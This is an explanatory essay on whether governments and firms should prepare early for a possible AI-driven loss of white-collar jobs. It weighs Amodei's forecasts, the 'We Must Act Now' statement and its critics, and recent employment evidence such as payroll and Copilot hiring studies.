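# Preparing for an AI-driven upheaval that may not come: waste, waiting and early action

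## The forecast and the choice it poses

Much white-collar work, such as law, accounting, programming, consulting and administration, consists of reading, writing and calculating. Since late 2022, AI companies have sold language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write, summarise and code) that do a growing share of those tasks. Some of the people who build the models, and some economists, think AI could cause a fast, large loss of white-collar work ("the upheaval"). Other economists expect slow change over decades, or more jobs than before. National statistics so far show no large loss. So governments, firms and workers have to decide how much to prepare, and in what way, for something that may never happen.

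### Amodei's forecast

The best-known version of the forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He was thinking particularly of technology, finance, law and consulting. One scenario he thought very possible combined a cure for cancer, 10% annual growth and a fifth of people without jobs. His window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, with a little under three and a half years left.

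The two figures measure different things, but rough numbers can connect them. Suppose the United States has 100 million white-collar jobs in a labour force of 170 million, and a fifth of those jobs are entry-level. Half of the entry-level jobs would then be 10 million, about 6% of the labour force. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so it would rise to about 10% if none of the 10 million people who lost those jobs found other work. That is the bottom of Amodei's range, and to reach 20%, the losses would have to spread well beyond junior office staff. HRD America's *What AI 'doom trolling' means for workforce planning* omits "entry-level" and says Amodei predicted the loss of 50% of white-collar jobs, which on these assumptions is five times what he said.

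Amodei's position has moved around since then. In January 2026 he repeated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. By May he sounded much milder. On a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he reached for the Jevons paradox, as Fortune (2026) reported. This is the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may end up using more of it in total. Applied to labour, it goes like this: AI takes over 90% of a job, the worker does the remaining 10%, that 10% grows to fill the working day, and the worker produces about ten times as much. (The argument saves every job only if customers want ten times the output. If they want three times the output, the firm needs three-tenths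 of the workers.)

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and he suggested that this may be because the technology replicates human thinking so broadly. He gave no percentage or date in that passage, so his claim was vaguer about size and timing than in the 2025 interview. It was more definite about duration, since in the interview he had said little about whether the lost jobs would come back. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, writes that Amodei moderated his warnings and then escalated them again, and also reports that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, does not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year from now.

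In September 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported on three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined for the US job market. Its headline figure was one in five white-collar jobs in four years. Because that figure covers all white-collar jobs, it is about twice as large as half of the entry-level ones, on the assumptions used earlier. In December, Amodei added that employment risks could affect how fast AI systems come into use in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*.

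Amodei sells the technology he is warning about, and sceptics say he is hyping it. In 2025 he replied that they should ask themselves what follows if the warning is right. That is a fair question whatever his motives, and people who don't sell AI models have started asking it too.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers released a short statement titled "We Must Act Now". Its four organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Buie-Moltz, in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, notes that Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, where he heads a programme on the economics of transformative AI. The statement is therefore not wholly independent of the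 company whose chief executive made the forecast, although the signatories speak for themselves, not for their employers.

The statement consists of three claims:

- AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years".
- This could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards.
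- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now. They should work to understand the economics of such powerful AI, and they should build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people.

More than 200 people signed at the outset, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The Decoder names Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Other signatories include the historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Axios places on the political right, and former officials such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to KSAT (2026).

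The statement they signed proposes no specific policy, such as a tax, benefit, law or budget. Axios attributes the broad support to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, more kindly describes the statement as a demand for the means to see clearly, from people who admit that they currently can't.

The signatures are probably weak evidence that the upheaval is coming. A few months earlier, Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, had sorted the main voices in this dispute into camps. He put Korinek among "the alarmed", who expect AI to substitute for a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, and Acemoglu among "the patient", who expect gradual change over several decades or longer. Both men signed, so the signatures are better evidence that people with quite different forecasts can agree that some kind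 of preparation should start now.

### Whether, when and in what shape

Three separate unknowns sit inside the question of what is coming.

One question is whether the harm will come at all. Tawil's third camp, "the excited", thinks AI will create more opportunities for human labour than it eliminates. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that when the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

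The timing is also uncertain. Amodei's forecast of displacement in one to five years and the patient camp's forecast of several decades call for very different action this year. A government that knew the upheaval would come, but not whether it would come in 2028 or 2045, would still not know whether to overhaul its benefit system now.

The shape of the upheaval is also uncertain. Anthropic (2026), a policy framework released alongside Amodei's June essay, distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market recovers, from an enduring restructuring in which employers permanently need much less human labour. It also warns that people might keep their jobs while pay, security and the quality of the work erode. The order of events matters too. In the scenario Axios described in 2025, employers stop opening new positions, then stop refilling old ones, and only then replace existing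 staff. The first people harmed would be young people who never got a job, and unemployment insurance would do little for them because it mostly pays people who have lost one. Amodei conceded in June that not knowing the shape of AI's effects had made it hard to design the right policies, even where the political will existed.

Uncertainty about the future is normal, and insurers make money from it. Suppose that 3 houses in every 1,000 burn down each year and that a fire costs $200,000 on average. The expected yearly loss per house is 0.003 × $200,000 = $600, and an insurer who charges somewhat more than that can make a profit without knowing which houses will burn. This is a risk with known odds, because the insurer has a long record of similar houses and everyone agrees on what can happen to them.

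An AI-driven upheaval is deeply uncertain, meaning that people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. If it would cost $1 trillion, an analyst who gives it a 40% chance expects a loss of $400 billion, while one who gives it a 2% chance expects a loss of $20 billion. There is no record of earlier AI upheavals to show which estimate is closer. The survey of economists doesn't settle the question either, because five out of sixteen is a count of opinions, not a 31% chance of net job losses.

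Researchers disagree even about basic terms, such as how "exposed" a job is to AI, which is often their starting point. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways of measuring exposure and found that the measures differed most on the jobs commonly flagged as at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, as Lichtenberg reports. There are respectable arguments for putting a probability on the upheaval anyway, but the number will mostly reflect a person's assumptions about how fast the models improve and how fast firms adopt them, and another competent person's number may be very different. In the Stanford release, Cunningham described the situation as "driving in the fog".

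### Six levels of preparation

"Preparing" can mean anything from adding a survey question to limiting what firms may do with AI. Early actions fall into roughly six levels, based on how much they cost and how hard they are to undo. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic's framework. Anthropic doesn't estimate what its proposals would cost, so the dollar amounts are rough estimates meant only to show scale.

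1. **Measuring** means collecting better and faster data on what AI does to work. A government could put AI questions into its labour surveys and require AI companies to report on how customers use their models. Brynjolfsson already runs a private version with the payroll company ADP, a dashboard that follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. The cost is perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, and an agency can drop a survey question whenever it likes.

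2. **Written plans** are responses that somebody works out in advance and leaves in a drawer: a draft bill for emergency income support, say, or a company's scenario plan for its own staff. Ten officials at $200,000 each for a year come to $2 million. To undo a plan, ignore it.

3. **Standing capacity** is staff and systems that can act at short notice. Many US states pay unemployment insurance through old computer systems that buckled under the claims of the pandemic, took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. If each of the fifty states spent $50 million on a replacement, the bill would be $2.5 billion. The states could not get that money back, though they would keep a system that works better in any ordinary recession.

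4. **Conditional rules** are laws that a legislature passes now and that take effect only if something measurable happens. Anthropic suggests longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, in every state, once unemployment is high enough. (The United States has had a programme of this type since 1970, but its triggers can fire late and unevenly.) Such a rule costs almost nothing until it fires, and then it may cost many billions. Repeal is easy beforehand and much harder once millions of households rely on the payments.

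5. **Spending now** means paying out before any harm appears. Anthropic's main example is an investment account for every American. A deposit of $1,000 for each of the 170 million people in the labour force would cost $170 billion. Congress could stop future deposits but could hardly claw back old ones. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses that come soon, and it wants to start early because savings compound. At a 7% return, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and just under $2,000 in ten, which is not much help to somebody who loses a job in 2029.

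6. **Restricting or steering the technology** covers rules and incentives that change how fast firms adopt AI or what they use it for. Anthropic says it would support government measures to manage the pace of displacement at around 10% unemployment, provided they bind every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Most of the cost never shows up in a budget, because it consists of goods, services and discoveries that arrive late. If AI were adding one percentage point a year to growth in a $30 trillion economy, a one-year delay would forgo about $300 billion of output. A legislature can repeal the rule afterwards, but it can't recover the year.

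The order is approximate, because a lavish computer system can cost more than a small spending programme, and a badly drafted rule can be harder to remove than either. Still, the levels differ enough that "should we prepare?" is six questions, and an argument that settles one may not apply to the others. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to the July statement on the grounds that policymakers would be steering AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". That is a serious objection to restricting the technology and, to some extent, to spending now, but not to measurement, which is how policymakers would learn what they are doing. Likewise, a convincing case for better labour statistics does not justify $170 billion of investment accounts.

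## The argument for doing nothing until harm appears

John Cochrane's complaint that policymakers would be steering AI blind is one piece of a longer argument against acting early. Several critics of the July statement make parts of it, though none of them sets it out in steps. Put together, it runs like this:

1. No large harm to workers from AI is visible.
2. Nobody knows what form the harm would take if it came.
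3. Acting early uses up resources and can do damage of its own.
4. If harm does appear, people can react to it then.

Therefore, governments should act only once harm appears.

The argument depends heavily on its last premise, that a late response will still work. The other three premises also hold for a house that isn't on fire: no harm is visible, nobody knows which room a fire would start in, and an extinguisher costs money. People still buy extinguishers, because it is too late to buy one once a fire has started. The case for waiting also depends on how soon statistics would show a loss and what each early action costs. The premise about ignorance needs a different test, because some preparations require a good forecast and others require hardly any.

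### Four critics and what each of them wants

Cochrane made this case in a 2024 essay, two years before the July statement. He was answering Daron Acemoglu, who had warned that disrupting complex social relations has unforeseen consequences and had called for urgent attention to them. Cochrane accepted the warning but argued, in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, that if nobody can foresee the consequences, the regulatory state is incapable of doing anything about them. Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes much of the essay's historical evidence. From movable type to social media, Cochrane says, nobody has ever foreseen the social results of a new technology, and most regulation has followed experience. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel.

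On a Cato Institute podcast about the July statement, he applied this to jobs. He argued that monks found other work after movable type, and farmers after the tractor, so it is sensible to wait and see, and to react "in real time" if trouble comes. In his view, anyone who wants a regulation should first document a market failure (a situation in which markets left to themselves produce a worse result than they could, as when a factory doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does), then show that the rule would fix it, and then consider how regulators might also fail. He also recommends keeping hiring and firing easy so that people who lose jobs to AI can find new ones, which is itself a way of preparing.

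Cochrane's claim that nobody has named the market failure isn't quite right. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) had proposed three candidates in February: incentives that steer firms and developers away from what helps workers, path dependence (early investment in one kind of technology makes more of the same kind easier), and a "pro-automation ideology" among AI researchers. Cochrane would probably contest the first, since skills ordinarily lose value in a market when a cheaper substitute arrives. Path dependence is a stronger candidate, but ideology is hard to count as a market failure.

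Mani Basharzad, who writes for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, goes furthest in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026). He wants governments to do nothing until there is "clear evidence of widespread economic harm". He argues that forecasts of lost entry-level jobs are only expectations, and cites an economist who finds such jobs growing fastest at the firms adopting AI most aggressively. Britain has more than a million people aged 16 to 24 who are not in work, education or training, which he blames on employer taxes, sickness benefits and the minimum wage. This example counts against his rule, because a million idle young people is certainly widespread harm, but people disagree about the cause. A government following the rule could spend years on that disagreement while the harm continued.

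Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, refused to sign the statement mainly because it contained no policies. He feared that his name would later lend weight to proposals he had never seen. He opens with what he calls the politician's fallacy, a line from the British television comedies about the minister Jim Hacker: "We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this." The mistake is to assume that because some action is needed, the proposed one must be, as if anyone who needs medicine must need cough syrup.

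Strictly speaking, the signatories haven't committed the fallacy, because they haven't proposed a specific measure. The fallacy is more useful as a warning about the next person to propose a bill. Cochrane thinks he has already found a case in an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that lists worker-owned firms and subsidised employment among the possible remedies. He says people have been promoting worker-owned firms for 70 years and AI is merely the newest reason. The same order also tells officials to review the evidence on early warning signals, which is a much newer idea. Smith's conclusion is milder than Basharzad's. He thinks inaction may be the right move on the economy, but he wants action on AI's threat to security.

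Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the statement's organisers, asked his longtime co-author Andrew McAfee to sign it. McAfee edited the text instead, in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026). He objects to "upstream governance", meaning new rules and institutions that governments design before they know what AI's effects will be. He prefers permissionless innovation, a phrase that the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* links to the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Under this approach, experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws deal with specific abuses. But McAfee does want governments to build the capability to respond, and they would have to start on that before any harm appears.

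### How much foresight each kind of preparation needs

Nobody knows what form the harm would take, and the statement's supporters agree. Tom Cunningham, another of the organisers, called it "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next" in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release. How much this uncertainty weakens the case for acting early depends on how much a measure relies on a forecast.

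Steering innovation to help workers relies heavily on forecasts. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Anton Korinek, who supports steering, lists the factors that decide whether an innovation helps workers: whether it makes them more productive or replaces them, how much of the value it creates goes to labour, how large the market is and how much demand grows when prices fall, and how well off the affected workers already are. To illustrate the effect of demand, suppose a tool lets each of 1,000 paralegals review twice as many contracts. If cheaper reviews lead clients to order one and a half times as many, law firms need 750 paralegals. If clients order three times as many, the firms need 1,500. An official deciding in the tool's first year whether to tax or subsidise it has to guess which will happen.

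Smith's examples suggest that the guess will often be bad. James Watt couldn't have predicted in 1765 what people would do with steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and salaries boomed. Laws based on predictions about a technology can also go wrong. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) mentions the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

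Supporters of steering can reply that a tool's design partly shows how it will affect workers. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through a repair step by step, so the airline no longer needs certified staff. The other recommends tests and procedures to a trained technician, which makes the technician's training more useful. The difference is clear on the day the tools go on sale. But the second tool draws on a vast set of cases from experienced technicians, and a developer could use the same cases to build the first. Only one of the five kinds of technological change in their framework, the creation of new tasks, is unambiguously good for workers, so someone still has to work out the effects of the other four.

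Some policies that Acemoglu and colleagues count as steering need much less foresight. The Hamilton Project, which published their paper, summarises a proposal to tax hiring and training the same way as equipment and software. If taxes add 25% to the cost of a worker and 5% to the cost of software, a $100,000 worker costs a firm $125,000 and a $110,000 program costs it $115,500. The firm therefore buys the program, even though it was more expensive before tax. Policymakers can equalise the two rates without forecasting AI in 2035, because they only need to know today's tax code. The paper's list also includes looser occupational licensing, which many free-market economists want anyway.

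How much steering is worth doing also depends on a government's other policies. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering brings larger benefits when the safety net is less efficient. As technology devalues labour, these benefits grow at first, but past a threshold they shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. So improving the benefit system weakens the case for steering, and a government that steers needs to know roughly where the threshold is.

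Retraining needs nearly as much foresight, because somebody has to choose what to teach. Tawil cites research on an earlier American programme whose effects faded, partly because the skills it taught went out of date. Technical and health courses seem to raise wages more than courses in sales or services, but technical professions are among those most exposed to AI. Wage insurance avoids this choice by paying part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job. Someone who goes from $80,000 to $55,000 might receive half the difference, $12,500 a year, whatever the new job is. An American scheme of this sort raised the probability of employment by an estimated 8% to 17%, according to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. But wage insurance helps only if there is a new job to take, and in a lasting restructuring there may not be one.

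Universal investment accounts don't require anyone to predict who will lose work, but their usefulness depends heavily on when the losses come, because the money needs years to grow. Conditional rules require a prediction about which economic measure will change. For example, longer unemployment benefits that start when unemployment is high would do little for people who keep their jobs while their pay falls.

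Standing capacity needs even less foresight. A state that can identify a million people and pay them within a week doesn't have to know beforehand why they will need the money. Written plans don't require anyone to predict the right future either. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine (Sablik, 2025), Anton Korinek recommends writing plans for several scenarios, including radical ones, and activating the right one once it is clear what is happening. He gives taxes as an example. Labour earns roughly two-thirds of American income and probably supplies more than two-thirds of tax revenue, so if labour income fell by 15%, revenue would fall by 10% or more. A treasury can work out now what it would tax instead, without deciding how likely such a fall is. Korinek suggests taxing consumption first, and eventually the capital behind AI systems.

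Measurement needs less foresight than other preparations. The Census Bureau asks businesses a yes-or-no question about whether they use AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot can look the same as a firm that has automated its accounts department. Asking how much they use it would improve the survey whichever forecast is right. Some foresight is still needed, since a statistician who expects layoffs may forget to count the vacancies that never opened. A list of possible harms is enough to prevent that, even if no one knows which will occur.

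On the podcast, Cochrane went further than doubting policymakers and asked what market failure was holding back research on AI. This objection has some force against speculative papers, but data collection passes his market failure test fairly easily. Everyone can use a published employment series whether or not they helped pay for it, so private firms will collect too little data. His 2024 essay also relies on institutions "to detect and remedy problems as they occur", and they can't detect a fall in junior hiring without counting junior hires.

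The less anyone can foresee, the weaker the case for steering AI or choosing courses for retraining, and the stronger the case for measuring what happens and for a payment system that works in any slump. Cochrane's inference from "unforeseen" to "incapable of doing anything" therefore holds only for policies that depend on prediction.

### Where both sides overreach

The critics tend to argue against intervening but then reject planning as well. Cochrane says there is no need to act before seeing the harm unless the aim is to stop the technology, which treats stopping it as the only early action available. Smith argues against large-scale interference in AI development, and a paragraph later says the best approach may be to sit there and do nothing. Basharzad makes the mistake most clearly. He quotes the signatories as demanding action "to create the incentives, guardrails, and institutions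 needed to ensure AI benefits society", but leaves out the start of the sentence, which calls for understanding the economics of transformative AI. He then argues, reasonably, that early regulation risks stifling innovation and protecting incumbent firms. Adding a question to a labour survey would do neither, but his conclusion would rule that out too.

This is the politician's fallacy turned round: something would be a mistake, this is something, therefore this would be a mistake.

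The supporters move just as quickly from "prepare" to "steer". The headline on the organisers' release was about preparing, but in the quotations below it, Brynjolfsson wants to guide AI to complement humans and Acemoglu wants to redirect it. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence cites "a high level of uncertainty" about the size and timing of the effects as part of the reason for steering, although such uncertainty is one of the better reasons to hold off. The statement itself puts understanding and steering in the same final sentence, so nobody could sign up for one without the other. Acemoglu has said that he helped revise the text, and Smith guesses that Acemoglu wrote the steering phrase.

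It is also the phrase that lost them most of these critics. Henderson, in *This is something*, accepts the statement's first two claims and finds "steer" the most troubling word in the third. McAfee was with them until the same clause. His rewritten version shows how little else divides them:

| | "We Must Act Now" | McAfee's version |
|---|---|---|
| AI becoming radically more powerful within ten years | "may" happen | "is likely to" happen |
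| Major gains in living standards | "could" come | "will" come |
| Harms | "could" come, including "large-scale job displacement" | "will" come, as "new risks, harms, and disruptions" |
| Speed | far faster than the Industrial Revolution | benefits and shocks "might come quickly" |
| Who must act, and when | economists, policymakers and technology leaders, now | the same people, now |
| What they must do | understand the economics, and build what is needed to steer AI | understand the economics, and build the capabilities to respond quickly and effectively |

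McAfee is more certain than the signatories that AI will do some harm. He drops their claims about its scale but keeps the words "must act now". A government that followed his version would measure, write plans and build standing capacity, and it could pass conditional rules without contradicting him. In practice, this is far from Basharzad's position, though both men appear in this dispute as opponents of the statement.

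### Korinek's reply, and the fear of organised interests

Korinek replies to the critics that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, he says in the organisers' release, but with AI they may have only a few years, so they can't improvise their institutions during the change. He disputes that people can wait to react until harm appears. If a new benefit system takes four years to build and the upheaval takes two, a government that starts building after the first bad employment report will finish two years after the damage is done.

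Cochrane could fairly object that he is waiting for evidence, which may arrive long before certainty does, but that helps his case only if the evidence comes early enough. Some of McAfee's readers doubted that it would, and one pointed out that Congress has still done nothing about social media's harms to children after more than a decade. Winter and Bullock, who write about AI governance in general rather than jobs, share the critics' distrust of early regulation but still reach Korinek's conclusion about institutions. They argue that recruiting scarce experts and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government should avoid regulating too much now and build up its ability to regulate well later. That is close to McAfee's position, and it seems to be the version of the critics' case that holds up best against Korinek's reply.

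The reply is a much weaker argument for steering AI. The risk of acting too late is a good reason to start early only if we know which way to steer. Korinek would steer AI towards helping workers in the near term, to buy time for building institutions that could support people if labour loses most of its value. Someone could support building those institutions but reject the steering.

Even a preparation that needs little foresight can go wrong if the wrong people design it. Cochrane worries that vague fears will become the public justification for rent-seeking, which is the pursuit of income through political favour instead of through better products. Taxi companies wanted protection from Uber, and now people want to protect Uber's drivers from Waymo's driverless cars. He argues that AI companies have a motive too, because they have spent enormous sums on models that go out of date in about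 six months and don't want newcomers building on their ideas. According to the podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, at least two signatories favour making companies convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before they release it. If an approval cost $50 million, that would be 0.5% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on its models, but half the budget of a start-up with $100 million. The economist Brad DeLong, reposting Smith's *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, suspects that the fuzzy wording is a "marketing funnel" for some faction's agenda, though he can't tell which.

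The worry is strongest for the measures that need the most foresight. As long as nobody can check whether a subsidy for "human-complementing" AI works, the firms that receive it can keep claiming that it does. Few companies would profit much from a better payroll survey, though Cochrane points out that the economists who would analyse it might benefit from the funding. Waiting doesn't prevent lobbying either. If the upheaval came and Congress had no plan, it would write one in a few weeks with millions of people newly out of work, and industries with drafts ready would have more influence than in a quiet year.

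## What the absence of visible job loss shows

The case for waiting assumes that AI has done no large, visible harm to workers, which is correct for the United States as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among graduates aged 25 and over, the group most exposed to a white-collar upheaval, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. In May 2025 Amodei thought unemployment could reach 10–20% in as little as a year, and that fastest version of his forecast has not come true.

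The fall in unemployment is less cheerful than it looks. About 900,000 fewer people were unemployed than in November 2025, but the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. The labour force shrank by a million, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If the same share of adults had been working or looking as a year earlier, and no more of them had found jobs, the rate would have been about 5.1%. Retirements probably explain part of the shrinkage, and nothing in the release connects the rest with AI. (A separate survey of employers shows average gains of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, so the two surveys disagree even on whether employment grew.)

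White-collar employment looks weaker than employment in the rest of the economy. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report calculations by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that Gina Raimondo co-founded. On a narrow definition that covers about 32 million jobs, white-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is also 1.5 million below where growth from 2005 to 2019 would have taken it, but that figure assumes the old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. The fall of 700,000 is a real loss, but at about 2% over three and a half years it is neither fast nor large.

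To separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes, economists usually compare the occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. That looks like a general weakening of the labor market, with no extra rise in unemployment in the more exposed occupations.

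Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing by calculating the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore an earlier mix. If clerks fell from 10% to 7% of workers, nurses rose from 5% to 8% and nothing else moved, the change would be 3%. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reports that the mix shifted slightly faster in the 33 months after the release of ChatGPT than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster pace began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved. The researchers concede that their method might miss a small disruption that is just starting, though it would detect a large one.

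### The fire on the stove

The best evidence of small-scale job loss from AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in ADP's data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

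On the plain comparison above, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. The headline figures in successive versions of the study, 13%, 16% and 19%, make the growth look faster because the first two came from a model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

The difference comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. People left or lost their jobs less often than before, in exposed occupations as much as in others. The declines also occur mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than as a helper, a pattern that is hard to explain by interest rates. But the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9 once the economists adjust for how many graduates each occupation employs. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Education might be the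 real cause, or it might be the channel through which AI acts, since language models are good at the sort of knowledge that people get from textbooks. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI is responsible.

The ranking of occupations by AI exposure is shaky. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this research depends on scores from 2023, which measured what a language model of that year could speed up. When another team applied the same scoring rules using three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The Stanford pattern holds under several alternative rankings, so this is a bigger problem for studies that use only one.

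A loss like this could easily go unnoticed in national totals. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in that group removes at most 0.11 × 0.57 × 0.10, or about 0.6%, of all jobs.

Two studies of new graduates reach different results, but both can be right. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the official household survey to see whether the class of 2026 had trouble finding work. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher in June, July and August than in earlier summers. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial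 employment was 5 percentage points lower and initial earnings 13% lower for graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. An average over all graduates dilutes a problem that affects a few subjects, and graduates who take lower-paying jobs outside their field still count as employed.

A general slump could also produce much of this. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) notes that seasonal hiring of teenagers had slowed even in industries that AI has barely affected.

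### What happens at firms that adopt AI

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so some researchers instead compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not. Their results conflict. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites one study that links adoption to slower junior hiring, a Danish study that finds no early-career decline specific to adopting workplaces, and a third in which firms using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

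*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) offers a reason for the conflict. In their data, the firms that bought Copilot early were hiring more people than other firms before it existed, so a direct comparison makes the tool look good for jobs.

They got round this by comparing firms whose contracts came up for review at different times. Large firms buy software through slow formal reviews, and all 5,414 firms in the sample already used GitHub's platform for storing code and reviewed their contracts on a fixed schedule. GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Because the firms had set these dates before Copilot existed, a difference in hiring between the two groups is probably due to Copilot.

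Monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower at the firms that had already had their review. The review changed the decision of only about a fifth of them, so the effect on that fifth must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that those firms made 29% fewer technical hires a quarter, or about 39 instead of 55 at an average firm. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady.

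Firms didn't fire more people, and their total technical headcount hadn't changed after a year. Hiring 16 fewer people a quarter is a reduction of only 0.2% of an average workforce of 8,000, so a firm can hire nearly a third fewer programmers for a long time without a noticeable change in its size.

This is probably the best evidence so far that AI reduces hiring, but it has clear limits. At least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 came from a wider slump, because the monthly hiring rate also dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% at firms that never bought Copilot. People these firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. The data end in June 2025, before rivals such as Claude Code had versions for large companies, so they cover weaker tools than firms use now. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. A 29% cut in hiring is bad publicity but could also help sell Copilot to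 finance directors, so it's hard to tell which way that interest would bias the study.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a mid-2026 survey of 1,435 German firms. Managers expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for entry-level staff than for experienced workers. In an experiment within the survey, they were less willing to use AI instead of a new recruit when the work required judgement, by about half a point on a five-point scale. These are stated intentions, and managers may not act on them.

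### How early would a signal show?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of an upheaval within five years. Suppose national data would show no visible job loss at this stage 70% of the time if an upheaval were coming, and 95% of the time if it weren't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain an upheaval, and 140 of those have no visible job loss now. Of the other 800, 760 have no visible job loss now. So 140 of the 900 futures without visible job loss lead to an upheaval, and the estimated chance falls from 20% to about 16%.

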